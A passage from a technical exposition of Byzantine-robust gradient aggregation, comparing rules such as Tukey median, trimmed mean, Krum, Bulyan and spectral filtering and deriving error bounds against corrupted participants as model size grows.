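The safe area is also the set of points with Tukey depth greater than f. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest number of inputs in any half-space that contains it, where a half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, including the hyperplane itself. If a half-space contains a point and at most f inputs, those inputs may all be corrupted, and the rest lie strictly on the other side, so the point is outside their hull. Conversely, if a point is outside the hull of some n − f inputs, some half-space contains the point and none of those inputs, so it contains at most the f others.

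The centerpoint theorem, which also follows from Helly's theorem, guarantees a point of depth at least n/(d + 1) for any n points in d dimensions. When n is greater than (d + 1)f, this depth is greater than f, which again shows that the safe area is not empty.

The Tukey median, Donoho and Gasko's generalization of the median, is a point of greatest depth, so it lies in the safe area whenever there is one. Its breakdown point falls to about 1/(d + 1) on worst-case data. For symmetric data in two or more dimensions, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, sketch why the breakdown point cannot exceed one third. In their example, the honest inputs are spread evenly over a ball and the corrupted share ε sits at one remote point. A half-space can contain the remote point and miss the ball, so the remote point's depth, as a share of all inputs, is ε. A half-space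 through the centre of the ball, facing away from the remote point, contains half the honest inputs, so the centre's depth is (1 − ε)/2. The two depths are equal at ε = 1/3, and the remote point is then a Tukey median.

In three or more dimensions, the limit drops to one quarter if the adversary can choose which honest inputs to replace. The adversary can remove inputs from one side to reduce the centre's depth to 1/2 − ε, which equals the remote point's depth when ε = 1/4.

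Both figures assume many more participants than parameters. Zhu and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee adds a term of order √(d/n) to the corrupted share. *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (Liu, Luo and Zuo, 2016) obtains one third as the limit when n grows and d stays fixed. With at most d + 1 inputs in general position, every point in the hull has depth one, so they all tie. Liu and colleagues average tied points, which here gives the plain mean. Any affine-equivariant rule must give the same result with so few inputs.

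### The price of affine equivariance

The worst-case limit of 1/(d + 1) applies to every affine-equivariant rule. According to *Statistical Barriers to Affine-equivariant Estimation* (2023), Maronna and Huber found this limit for well-known estimators in the 1970s, which led statisticians to look for better ones. The limit is less strict when the inputs are in general position. Davies showed in 1987 that an affine-equivariant estimate of the covariance matrix has a breakdown point of at most ⌊(n − d + 1)/2⌋/n.

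The formula comes from a two-scenario argument. Any d inputs lie on a common hyperplane, so stretching space at right angles to it moves only the other n − d inputs. If the adversary replaces half of those with their stretched versions, the result could equally have come from corrupting the original sample or the stretched one. For 1,000 participants, the limit is 49.5 per cent with 10 parameters, 5 per cent with 900 and 0.1 per cent with 999.

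Dropping affine equivariance does little harm in training, because gradient descent already depends on the units of the parameters. Keeping it also rules out protection when many participants each send a few bad coordinates. A change of coordinates can spread those errors over the whole vector, and *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) concludes that no affine-equivariant estimator of location and covariance is robust to them.

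### Keeping each coordinate in the honest range

Box validity, a weaker requirement than convex validity, requires each coordinate of the output to lie between the smallest and largest honest values of that coordinate. A rule can meet it by sorting the n values for each coordinate, setting aside the f smallest and f largest, and staying within the range of the rest. This works for any number of parameters as long as n > 2f, and both the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean satisfy box validity this way.

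The honest box can be much larger than the honest hull. If the honest values span a width w in every coordinate, opposite corners of the box are w√d apart, so box validity alone does not ensure a small error. In *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) study how close a rule can come to the honest average while satisfying one of these requirements.

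The average of any group of n − f inputs could be the honest average. The measure divides the output's distance from the honest average by the radius of the smallest ball containing all these candidates. Choosing the ball's centre as the output always gives a ratio of at most 1.

The error can be large even when the ratio is good, because corrupted inputs can enlarge the ball. For the vectors A to E, the candidates run from (2, 2) to (26.75, 26.75). The ball has a radius of 17.5, and its centre, at about (14.4, 14.4), is that far from the honest average. By contrast, (f, κ)-robustness compares the error with the scatter of the honest inputs alone. Cambus and colleagues recognize this weakness of the ratio and add a validity requirement.

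For box validity, their lower bound uses the following inputs. Let m be the smaller of d and ⌊(n − f)/f⌋. For each of m coordinates, f honest inputs have the value x there and 0 elsewhere. All other inputs, including the corrupted ones, are zero vectors. In every coordinate, at most f values differ from 0, and those could all be corrupted, so box validity forces the output to be the zero vector. The honest average is √m · fx/(n − f) away. Two candidate averages are at most √2 · fx/(n − f) apart, and the radius cannot exceed that distance, so

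ratio ≥ √(½ · min{⌊(n − f)/f⌋, d}).

The paper's abstract omits the square root over (n − f)/f, but its introduction includes it, and the proof supports including it. The bound for this example can be raised to √m, because every candidate lies within fx/(n − f) of the honest average. Cambus and colleagues give an upper bound, showing that a rule satisfying box validity can keep the ratio to at most 2√min{n, d}.

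The growth with m comes from the choice of measure. In the same example, the total variance of the honest inputs is mfx²(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared error by this variance gives f/(n − 2f), which does not depend on m and equals the lower bound for every rule.

Convex validity can force a much larger ratio, even with enough participants. In one example, there are 102 inputs in 100 dimensions, and one is corrupted. Two inputs are at zero, and the other 100 are very close to a point P at distance 1 from zero, each displaced slightly in its own direction. The safe area then contains only the zero vector. If the corrupted input is one of the two at zero, 100 of the 101 honest inputs are near P, but the rule must still return zero. The error is 0.99, the radius is about 0.005, and the ratio is 200, or 2d.

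The abstract gives a ratio of √(2d) for convex validity, but this construction rules that out. The body of the paper states 2d for both the lower and upper bounds, although the proof of the upper bound arrives at 2d + 1.

The next table compares these requirements for 1,000 participants, 10 of them corrupted. Every (f, κ)-robust rule satisfies strong validity, which requires only that the output equal the honest inputs when those inputs are all identical.

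| Requirement | Participants needed with a server | Best ratio, d = 50 | Best ratio, d = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong validity | n > 2f | 2 | 2 |
| Box validity | n > 2f | between 5 and 14.1 | between 7.0 and 63.2 |
| Convex validity | n > (d + 1)f | between 100 and 101 | impossible |

Minimum-diameter averaging achieves the ratio of 2. It chooses the n − f inputs with the smallest maximum distance between any two of them and returns their average. For the vectors A to E, this average is (2, 2).

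Cambus and colleagues compared minimum-diameter averaging with a box rule by training a classifier of handwritten digits with ten participants, where the corrupted ones reversed the sign of their gradients. When each participant held only two kinds of digit and one was corrupted, minimum-diameter averaging reached 82 per cent accuracy and the box rule 76 per cent. With two corrupted participants, the box rule still reached 57 per cent, but minimum-diameter averaging became unstable. With three, both failed. Minimum-diameter averaging has the better worst-case ratio, but it did not make training more stable here, although one data set and one attack are not enough to rank the rules in general.

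### What a designer can give up

A designer of a large model has to give up convex validity. If the problem has a known convex set of permitted solutions, the server can make up for much of the loss by moving the output to the nearest permitted point. This never takes the output further from the honest average, because that average is itself permitted. Gradients usually have no such restriction, so in practice the update may have the opposite sign from every honest gradient along a direction that combines several parameters.

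Box validity preserves this agreement for individual parameters, so if every honest gradient would increase a parameter, the update cannot decrease it. The trimmed mean satisfies box validity, and its guaranteed error relative to total variance is close to the lower bound. A designer who measures error that way therefore has little reason to give up box validity.

The geometric median doesn't guarantee that the output stays among the honest inputs. If two honest participants send (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a corrupted one sends (1, 0), the geometric median is about (0.58, 0). The update then changes the first parameter, although both honest participants sent 0 for it.

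## Does the unavoidable error grow with the number of parameters?

Each error floor derived so far is the scatter of the honest vectors times a factor that does not depend on the number of parameters, d. The scatter itself may depend on d, though. If honest vectors differ more along some single direction in a larger model, the unavoidable error grows with the model. If each new parameter only adds its own noise, the error of the common robust rules grows in proportion to √d, but the error of better rules does not.

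### The argument that large models cannot be secure

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that nobody can train a large model that is both highly accurate and secure against malicious users. For corrupted inputs, they rely on a theorem about vectors of length at most Δ, which they prove with a two-scenario argument. They place n − f inputs at −Δu and the other f at Δu, where u is any vector of length one.

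If all the inputs at −Δu are honest, the honest average is −Δu. But f of them may be corrupted instead. The honest group then has n − 2f inputs at −Δu and f inputs at Δu, and its average is

−Δu + (2f / (n − f)) · Δu.

The two averages are 2fΔ/(n − f) apart, so any output is at least fΔ/(n − f) away from one of them.

The bound depends on the number of parameters, d, only through Δ, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect to be about √d, the length of a vector whose d coordinates each have a size of about 1. For a model with 10¹² parameters, Δ is then a million. If one user in a thousand is malicious, f/(n − f) is 1/999, so the error is at least 1,001 and the squared error at least 1,002,000. They conclude that no rule can guarantee a squared error below 10⁶. Their stated theorem has an extra factor of one half and gives only about 500,000, but their proof supports the larger figure. They also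 call one malicious user in a thousand extremely optimistic, since Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in 2019.

A simple learning problem connects averaging with training. Each user holds a vector, and the user's loss is the squared distance between the model's parameters and that vector. The total loss is lowest at the average of the vectors, so a secure training method for this problem is also a secure way to average. The limits on secure averaging therefore apply to this problem, so no training method is secure for every task. Language modelling could still be easier than the worst task.

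In both scenarios here, the honest average is almost a million units long, so an error of 1,001 is only 0.1 per cent. The error matters more with the symmetric inputs used earlier for the κ bound, where f inputs are at −Δu, n − 2f are at zero and f are at Δu. The honest average is then 1,001 units long in one of two opposite directions, and the server cannot tell which, so it doesn't know the sign of the correct update.

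The theorem is close to the best possible if the designer knows only the length limit. If the server shortens every vector longer than Δ to length Δ and then takes the plain mean, each of the f corrupted vectors is at most 2Δ from the honest average. The mean is therefore off by at most 2fΔ/n, which is less than twice the floor. A much smaller error requires knowing something about the honest vectors besides their length.

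### Long vectors and long lines

El-Mhamdi and colleagues support Δ ≈ √d with a calculation about sampling noise. If each data point gives a gradient with independent noise of variance σ² in every coordinate, a user who averages over m data points sends a vector about σ√(d/m) from the true mean. This distance grows with √d but shrinks as users contribute more data. With σ = 1, 10,000 data points per user and 10¹² parameters, the distance is typically 10,000, rather than the million given by Δ ≈ √d. Using that distance as Δ lowers the floor on the squared error from a million to about 100.

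A bigger problem with combining this calculation and the theorem is that the noise explains why honest vectors are long but gives no reason to expect them to line up as they do in the proof. The noise is long because it has a small component in each of 10¹² directions. Along any one direction fixed in advance, its variance before averaging over data points is only σ², or 1 in this example. The theorem instead places vectors of the same length on a single line, and in its second scenario the honest vectors have a variance of about four billion along u.

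Disagreement between users could make the unavoidable error grow with the number of parameters, d. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that users complete a phrase such as "the greatest of all time tennis player is" with different names, and more data from each user won't make them agree. If two groups of users want different models, their gradients may differ in a consistent direction. If the gradients also differ by a fixed amount in every parameter, the distance between the groups grows like √d, and so does the unavoidable error.

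The claim therefore depends on how the largest directional variance of honest gradients changes as models get larger. The noise calculation gives the total variance, so it cannot settle this. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recognize that heterogeneity is the bottleneck, and they cite several proofs that an honest majority is enough when all users draw plenty of data from the same distribution.

### How the common rules lose a factor of √d

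The error of many robust rules grows with √d even when the honest vectors contain only independent noise. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, one per cent of the inputs are corrupted, and there are enough participants to make ordinary sampling error negligible.

The coordinate-wise median can be off by 0.0127σ in each coordinate, which is the smallest worst-case error possible in one dimension. But the corrupted vectors can cause this shift in all coordinates at once. By Pythagoras' theorem, d equal shifts combine into one that is √d times as large, so with a million parameters the median can be 12.7σ from the honest average.

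The trimmed mean has the same problem. When all corrupted values lie far to the right in a coordinate, it discards them along with roughly the lowest one per cent of the honest values. The remaining values average 0.027σ too high. Over a million such coordinates, the combined error is 27σ.

The geometric median does not work one coordinate at a time, but its error is no smaller. It is the point at which the unit vectors towards the inputs sum to zero. Suppose 1% of the inputs are corrupted and all lie far away in one direction. Each of them pulls the output that way with a force of 1. An honest input is about σ√d away, almost entirely at right angles to this pull, so when the output has moved a distance s, the honest input pulls it back with a force of about s/(σ√d). The forces balance when s is about 0.0101σ√d, or 10.1σ for a million parameters.

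Krum has a different weakness, which *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) traces to its reliance on distances. Two honest vectors with independent noise are about σ√(2d) apart, which is 1,414σ for a million parameters. A vector at the honest average would be only about 1,000σ from each of them. If an attacker shifts one coordinate of that central vector by 1,000σ, its distance to a typical honest vector rises to √(1,000² + 1,000²)σ = 1,414σ, so it is no further from the honest vectors than they are from one another. Distance alone therefore gives no basis for rejecting this vector, even though nearly all the honest values of the shifted coordinate lie within a few σ of their average.

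Krum returns a single noisy input, so its error would be about 1,000σ even without corruption. A corrupted input can have all of that error in one parameter, whereas an uncorrupted input has about σ in each. Bareilles and colleagues prove that Krum's coefficient κ is at least (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) when n is even. For 1,000 inputs with 10 corrupted, this lower bound is about 1.02, and it stays near 1 however rare corruption becomes.

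MultiKrum, which practitioners often prefer, averages several of the inputs with the lowest Krum scores. Averaging n − f of them removes most of the noise from the honest inputs. But the average can include all f corrupted vectors, each about σ√d from the centre in the same direction, which moves the output by about fσ√d/(n − f). Bareilles and colleagues show that κ for this version is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f, four times the lower bound that applies to every rule.

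The next table gives the worst-case errors under these assumptions. For the two versions of Krum, the figures are lower bounds, so the true worst case may be higher.

| Rule, 1% of inputs corrupted | Error | Error with a million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.0127σ√d | 12.7σ |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.027σ√d | 27σ |
| Geometric median | 0.0101σ√d | 10.1σ |
| MultiKrum, averaging n − f inputs | 0.0101σ√d | 10.1σ |
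| Krum | σ√d | 1,000σ |
| Best possible rule | of order 0.01σ | of order 0.01σ |

The last row gives the unavoidable error for Gaussian inputs, which is of order ε and does not depend on d. With a million parameters, even the best of the common rules has an error about a thousand times larger.

### What Bulyan repairs

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault designed a rule called Bulyan to stop an attacker from hiding a large error in one coordinate of a corrupted vector. Bulyan first applies a distance-based rule such as Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen input from the pool each time, until it has selected n − 2f inputs. Then, in each coordinate, it takes the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

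The second stage limits the damage because at least n − 3f of the selected inputs are honest, and it averages only n − 4f values in each coordinate. If one of those values is corrupted, at least one honest value was left out, and that honest value is at least as far from the median. The median lies within the honest range because most of the selected inputs are honest. A corrupted value of 1,000σ therefore cannot enter the average in a coordinate where all the honest values lie within a few σ of one another.

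Bulyan tolerates fewer corrupted participants than Krum. It requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so with 100 participants it tolerates 24 corrupted ones, while Krum tolerates 48. In experiments on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets, El Mhamdi and colleagues found that an attack exploiting the hidden coordinate could ruin training with the earlier rules, while training with Bulyan converged as if the updates had used only honest gradients.

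Bulyan reduces the attacker's leeway in one coordinate by a factor of √d, from about σ√d with Krum to order σ, where σ is the noise in one coordinate. The paper gives the reduction as from at least a root of d to order 1/√d, which looks like a factor of d when the root is a square root, but the two figures use different units. The first is a multiple of the noise in one coordinate, and the second is a multiple of the noise in the whole vector, which the analysis assumes is spread evenly over the coordinates.

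Bulyan's guarantee applies to each coordinate separately. It prevents a large error in any one coordinate, but errors of order σ in all d coordinates can still add up to a total error of order σ√d.

### Rules whose error does not grow with √d

In 2016, computer scientists found efficient rules that avoid nearly all of this growth. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gives error bounds for Gaussian inputs and for other distributions with bounded fourth moments, a condition that limits how often extreme values occur. When the variance is the same in every direction, these bounds are within a factor of order √(log d) of the best possible. For a million parameters, √(log d) is about 3.7 and √d is 1,000. For 10¹² parameters, they are about 5.3 and a million. The paper's rule needs only slightly more inputs than ordinary averaging needs when there is no corruption.

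Diakonikolas and colleagues developed a spectral filter at about the same time. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* describes a recent adaptation, the Covariance-Agnostic Filter, whose worst-case error does not depend on d at all relative to the largest directional variance. To state this guarantee, the paper generalizes (f, κ)-robustness. For a group S of n − f inputs with average a(S) and covariance matrix Σ(S), it requires

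‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − a(S)‖² ≤ κ · ‖Σ(S)‖,

where the designer chooses how to measure the size of the matrix Σ(S). The trace gives the usual definition with the total variance. The operator norm, another name for the spectral norm, gives the stricter definition with the largest directional variance. The filter satisfies the stricter definition with a κ of order f/(n − 2f).

The lower bound of f/(n − 2f) holds under both definitions, so the filter is optimal up to a constant factor. If the largest variance in any direction stays bounded as a model grows, the unavoidable error from corrupted inputs also stays bounded.

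The paper says the stricter definition could gain a factor of √d, based on comparing the operator norm with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues). Comparing the operator norm with the trace instead gives a gain of up to d in the squared error, or √d in the distance from the honest average.

### Why the trimmed mean is both near-optimal and weak

Under these definitions, the trimmed mean is close to optimal relative to total variance but can lose a factor of √d relative to the largest directional variance, so researchers can both call it close to optimal and criticize it as very poor. A single set of inputs with a million parameters shows both.

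Suppose each coordinate of each honest vector is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. One per cent of the participants are corrupted and send the zero vector. There are again enough participants to make sampling noise negligible.

The average of the honest inputs is 0.01 in every coordinate. The trimmed mean discards the largest one per cent of values in each coordinate, and only 0.99 per cent of all inputs have a 1 there, so it discards every 1 and returns the zero vector. The distance from the honest average is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, so the squared error is 100.

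Each coordinate has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Because the coordinates are independent, this is also the variance along every direction, and the total variance is a million times as large.

| Measure of honest scatter | Value | Squared error of the trimmed mean divided by it | Floor f/(n − 2f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 9,900 | 0.0101 | 0.0102 |
| Largest directional variance | 0.0099 | 10,101 | 0.0102 |

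In terms of total variance, the trimmed mean's error here is close to the best worst-case guarantee any rule can have. But its squared error is about a million times the lower bound based on the largest variance in any direction. The filter's squared error is guaranteed to be at most a constant times 0.0102 × 0.0099. Even if that constant were 100, the filter's unsquared error would be at most about 0.1, compared with 10 for the trimmed mean.

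Lowering κ, the coefficient relative to total variance, would not stop the error from growing with the number of parameters. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* analyses a rule based on the Huber estimator, which limits how strongly a remote input can pull the output. Its κ is at most 2f/(n − 3f), about twice the floor when corruption is rare. With the Gaussian noise considered earlier, each remote input can still pull with strength about σ√d, so one per cent corruption can move the output by about 10σ in a model with a million parameters.

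The trimmed mean does badly in the example because it is computed separately for each coordinate. In any one coordinate, so few participants sent a 1 that all of them could be corrupted. But different participants sent ones in different coordinates, and each honest vector contains about 10,000 ones, so all the ones could be false only if nearly every participant were corrupted. A rule that uses whole vectors can exclude that possibility. It can also detect that the corrupted vectors, which contain no ones, differ from the rest.

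### When corruption can strike different participants in each coordinate

Trimming each coordinate separately makes sense if corrupted values can come from different participants in different coordinates. Xie and Koyejo (2018) study this more general kind of failure in *Phocas*. They argue that earlier rules suffer from the "curse of dimensionality" because they rely on Euclidean distance, and that rules based on the trimmed mean do not. Their claim is consistent with the total-variance guarantee, whose coefficient does not depend on d.

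In this setting, though, the unavoidable error does grow with the number of parameters, d, relative to the largest variance in any direction. Take the honest distribution from the previous example and suppose that slightly more than one per cent of the values in each coordinate may be corrupted. If all the ones are honest, the true mean is 0.01 in every coordinate. If corruption produced all the ones, every honest vector is zero, and so is the true mean. The server receives the same vectors in both cases, but the true means are 0.01√d apart, so any rule is off by at least 0.005√d in one of them. With a million parameters, that error is 5, although the honest variance is at most 0.0099 in every direction in both cases.

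The filter avoids this lower bound only because its guarantee assumes that at least n − f participants send entirely uncorrupted vectors. A fault that corrupted a few random coordinates in every participant's gradient would violate that assumption, even if it affected only a tiny share of all the numbers sent.

### The number of participants limits the gain

The full gain of √d also requires more honest participants than parameters, because the total variance of n − f honest vectors is at most n − f − 1 times their largest directional variance. With 1,000 participants, 10 of them corrupted, replacing a total-variance guarantee with a directional one that has the same coefficient reduces the guaranteed error by a factor of at most √989, or about 31. This limit is the same whether the model has a million parameters or 10¹².

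## What can the best rules achieve when there are far more parameters than participants?

With a hundred participants and a billion parameters, every rule's distance from the honest average grows with √d. Spectral filtering avoids this growth only if the variance of the honest vectors stays bounded in every direction. But for a hundred noisy vectors in a billion dimensions, the largest variance in any direction is about ten million times that of the distribution they come from. Filtering may still beat the medians, but by a factor of at most about √f.

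### How spectral filtering works

In high dimensions, a server often cannot recognize corrupted vectors one at a time, even when together they move the mean a long way. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this the key conceptual difficulty. Discarding vectors that are unusually far out catches only the crudest attacks. A spectral filter looks for the effect that corrupted vectors have as a group:

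1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining vectors.
2. Find the direction u in which these vectors vary most, and the variance λ along it.
3. If λ is below a threshold Γ, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each vector lies from the average along u. Remove vectors at random, with a higher probability for those further out, and go back to step 1.

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that removes each vector with probability equal to its distance along u divided by the largest such distance, so the furthest vector is always removed. The paper gives thresholds between about 4.5 and 9 times the honest variance. The filter has to find u again in every round because attackers can place their vectors along several perpendicular directions.

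### Why corrupted vectors cannot move the mean without adding variance

Let a be the average of the honest vectors, b the average of the corrupted ones and g the distance between a and b. If a share ε of the inputs is corrupted, the average of all inputs is (1 − ε)a + εb. Corruption therefore moves the average from a toward b by a distance δ = εg.

Along the line from a to b, the variance of all inputs has three parts:

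(1 − ε) · (honest variance) + ε · (corrupted variance) + ε(1 − ε)g².

The first two parts are the scatter within each group, and the third comes from the gap between the groups. Neither of the first two can be negative. Substituting g = δ/ε in the third gives

variance along the line ≥ (1 − ε)δ²/ε.

A small group has to lie far out to move the mean, and variance grows with the square of that distance. If the largest variance in any direction is at most Γ, it follows that

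δ ≤ √(εΓ/(1 − ε)),

which is of order √ε for a fixed Γ.

Filtering also removes some honest vectors, and the same calculation limits the damage. Treat the removed honest vectors as the outlying group and the ones that stay as the main group. If the honest variance is at most σ² in every direction, removing f of the n − f honest vectors moves their average by at most σ√(f/(n − 2f)). A filter that stops after removing no more than f honest vectors therefore has a total error of at most

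(√Γ + σ) · √(f/(n − 2f)).

With Γ = 9σ², this is four times σ√(f/(n − 2f)), the error floor for inputs of bounded variance.

The last step is to show that the filter removes mostly corrupted vectors. The argument is simplest if the filter removes each vector with probability proportional to its squared distance from the average along u. These squared distances add up to nλ over all n vectors. The honest vectors contribute at most (1 − ε)nσ² through their own scatter, and another (1 − ε)nδ² because the average has moved away from them. By the inequality above, the second contribution is at most εnλ. With ten per cent corruption, the honest share of the total is at most 0.9σ²/λ + 0.1, which is below one half whenever λ exceeds 2.25σ². Above that level, a round removes more corrupted vectors than honest ones on average. The thresholds of 4.5 and more leave a margin for later rounds, when fewer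 honest vectors remain.

Published guarantees can be much weaker than this. Lee and colleagues also analyse a filter that needs no threshold and stops when the largest variance settles. They prove an expected error of at most √20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ, where σ² is the largest variance of the honest inputs in any direction. At ε = 1/12, the largest corrupted share their theorem allows, the bound is about 116σ, while the floor is about 0.32σ. The bound also gets worse as corruption becomes rarer, and it is near-optimal only in that it doesn't contain d.

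### An attack that only the filter notices

Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, honest participants send vectors with independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, and there are so many participants that sampling noise is negligible. Ten per cent are corrupted, and each sends an ordinary noisy vector with 0.1 added to every coordinate.

The addition is only a tenth of a standard deviation in each coordinate, and it raises the typical distance from the centre from 100 to 100.5. Neither change would arouse suspicion. But along the diagonal direction, in which all coordinates increase together, the addition shifts the corrupted vectors by 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 standard deviations. This moves the plain mean by δ = 1. The coordinate-wise median moves by about 0.01 in each coordinate, which is also a total distance of about 1.

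The variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 10 along the diagonal and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so the filter picks the diagonal. The honest vectors project to around 0 on the diagonal and the corrupted ones to around 10, so the filter can remove the corrupted ones almost cleanly.

A more careful attacker adds 0.03 to each coordinate. The shift along the diagonal is then 3 and the variance is only 1.81. A filter with a threshold of 4.5 therefore stops at once and returns the plain mean, which is off by 0.3. This attacker can increase the shift to at most 6.2 without crossing the threshold, which gives an error of 0.62.

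A server that knows the honest covariance can use a lower threshold, because only variance above the honest level is evidence of corruption. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) gives a general bound for honest data with variance close to 1 in every direction. If the largest variance of the received data is at most 1 + λ, the mean is off by at most a constant times s + √(ελ), where s depends on how much the honest mean and variance can change when a share ε of the honest data is removed. For data with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, s is of order ε√log(1/ε), and √(ελ) is equally small when λ is of order ε log(1/ε). Diakonikolas and Kane note that no rule can do better for this class of distributions. At one per cent corruption, ε√log(1/ε) is about 0.02, compared with 0.1 for √ε.

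### How many participants a dimension-free guarantee needs

The guarantees that papers often call dimension-free require enough data. The filter's error bound compares the output with the average of the honest vectors and uses their variance. If the target is instead the mean of the distribution, even the average of the n − f honest vectors is about σ√(d/(n − f)) away from it.

For distributions of bounded variance, the total error is then of order

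σ · (√(d/n) + √ε).

The first term is sampling noise, and the second is the effect of corruption. The sum stays of order √ε only if d/n is at most about ε, so n must be at least of order d/ε. For Gaussian data, the smallest achievable effect of corruption is of order ε. Keeping sampling noise that small requires n to be at least of order d/ε², which is the sample size in the Gaussian result of Diakonikolas and Kane.

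| Parameters d | Corrupted share ε | Participants for bounded variance, d/ε | Participants for Gaussian data, d/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 10% | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| 1 billion | 1% | 100 billion | 10 trillion |

These figures leave out constant factors, but no realistic constant would bring them near the few hundred participants of a typical training round. Better analysis cannot remove the sampling term either. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2020) showed that iterative filtering already achieves nearly the sampling error expected from Gaussian data, even if the honest distribution has only a finite covariance.

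With too few participants, the filter also lacks a baseline for spotting unusual vectors. Suppose 90 honest vectors have a billion coordinates with independent noise of variance 1. Each vector is about 31,600 long, and any two are almost perpendicular. Their total variance of about a billion is spread over only 89 directions, or about 11 million in each. A corrupted vector can extend thousands of units along its own direction without looking unusual, because every honest vector does the same.

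### What is unavoidable for Gaussian data

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved the lower bound behind the squared error of order d/n + ε² given earlier for Gaussian vectors. Up to a factor of two, that sum equals

max(d/n, ε²).

This lower bound holds for every n and d, even for an adversary that cannot see the honest vectors. The Tukey median provably matches the bound when ε is below one fifth, and the proof can raise that limit towards one third. This guarantee requires d/n to be below some constant, so it doesn't cover a large model with few participants.

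As long as ε² is below d/n, sampling noise dominates and corruption raises the error by at most a constant factor. The number of corrupted inputs εn can therefore be as large as √(nd). For the coordinate-wise median, whose squared error is of order d · max(1/n, ε²), the limit is only √n. With a million participants and 10,000 parameters, the Tukey median can tolerate about 100,000 corrupted inputs in this sense, and the coordinate-wise median about 1,000.

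With 100 participants and a billion parameters, d/n is ten million, while ε² cannot exceed one quarter, so no corrupted share below one half changes the lower bound. Corruption can still increase the error under a poor rule, but even a perfect defence would leave the server's estimate thousands of units from the true mean.

Participants can reduce the noise by averaging over more training examples before they send anything. Yin and colleagues include this in their lower bound. With m examples at each of n participants, noise of variance σ² per coordinate in each example, and each participant corrupted with probability ε, any rule has an error of at least the order of

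σ · (ε/√m + √(d/(nm))).

(The paper uses n and m the other way round.) The second term is ordinary sampling noise from nm examples. The first comes from comparing two scenarios with different means. To make them indistinguishable, the adversary has to make all m examples of a participant look alike in both scenarios. Joined end to end, those examples form one Gaussian vector whose mean is m copies of the original mean, so the distance between the two scenarios' mean vectors is √m times the difference between the original means. The adversary can therefore hide a difference of about 2εσ/√m. The limit holds even if every participant sends all its raw data.

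With n = 100 participants, m = 10,000 examples per participant, a billion parameters, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the corruption term is 0.001 and the sampling term is about 32. More examples per participant would shrink both terms at the same rate, so the sampling term would stay about 32,000 times as large. More participants or fewer parameters would lower the ratio.

Yin and colleagues' upper bounds show how hard this regime is to analyse. Their theorem for training with the coordinate-wise median requires more than four participants per parameter. The one for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to d, the number of parameters. They left the best possible dependence on d as an open problem.

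Their experiments went much better than the theorems suggest. They trained a logistic regression with about 7,850 parameters on handwritten digits, using only 40 participants. Without corruption, it reached 88.0 per cent accuracy. When two participants used false labels, accuracy fell to 76.8 per cent with the plain mean, but only to 87.2 per cent with the median and 86.9 per cent with the trimmed mean. False labels are a mild attack, however, because the two participants did not choose their gradients to exploit the rule.

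### Corrupted participants who imitate honest ones

A simple attack limits what any rule can achieve when d is much larger than n. The bound below is derived here rather than taken from a paper. Each corrupted participant sends a vector drawn independently from the distribution of honest vectors. All n vectors the server receives then have the same distribution, so the f corrupted ones cannot be identified from the vectors themselves.

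Suppose f of the n participants, chosen at random, are corrupted, and the noise has variance σ² in each of d coordinates. Let x̄ be the average of all n vectors, and let a be the average of the honest ones. For given vectors, a depends on which participants are corrupted, and its mean over all possible choices is x̄. The output x̄ therefore has the smallest expected squared distance from a, so no rule beats the plain mean under this attack.

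With b again as the corrupted average, the plain mean's error is

x̄ − a = (f/n) · (b − a).

The averages a and b come from n − f and f independent draws, so their expected squared distance is

σ²d · (1/(n − f) + 1/f) = σ²d · n/(f(n − f)).

Multiplying by f²/n² gives the bound for every rule F:

expected ‖F − a‖² ≥ σ² · d · f/(n(n − f)).

In the smallest case, with two numbers, one of them honest, the best output is the midpoint. Its squared error is a quarter of the squared difference between the numbers. This error averages σ²/2, which matches the formula.

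For n = 100, f = 10, d = 10⁹ and σ = 1, the bound on the squared error is about 1.11 million, or a distance of about 1,050. The average of the honest inputs is about 3,330 from the true mean.

Pure imitation does no harm to a server that wants the true mean. The corrupted vectors are then extra data, and the average of all 100 vectors is about 3,160 from the true mean, slightly closer than the honest average. The bound rules out a guarantee that the output stays close to the honest average, which is the kind of guarantee (f, κ)-robustness gives.

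An attacker can still use this leeway to push the model in a chosen direction. Suppose each of the ten corrupted participants takes a fresh draw and adds 10,000 units along the same direction. Each corrupted vector becomes only five per cent longer, but the average of all inputs moves 1,000 units in that direction. The largest variance roughly doubles, too little to trigger a filter with a threshold of 4.5 times the honest variance. A server that knew the noise level exactly could notice the extra length, but Lee and colleagues point out that the honest variance is hard to estimate in practice because a server rarely has gradients it knows to be clean.

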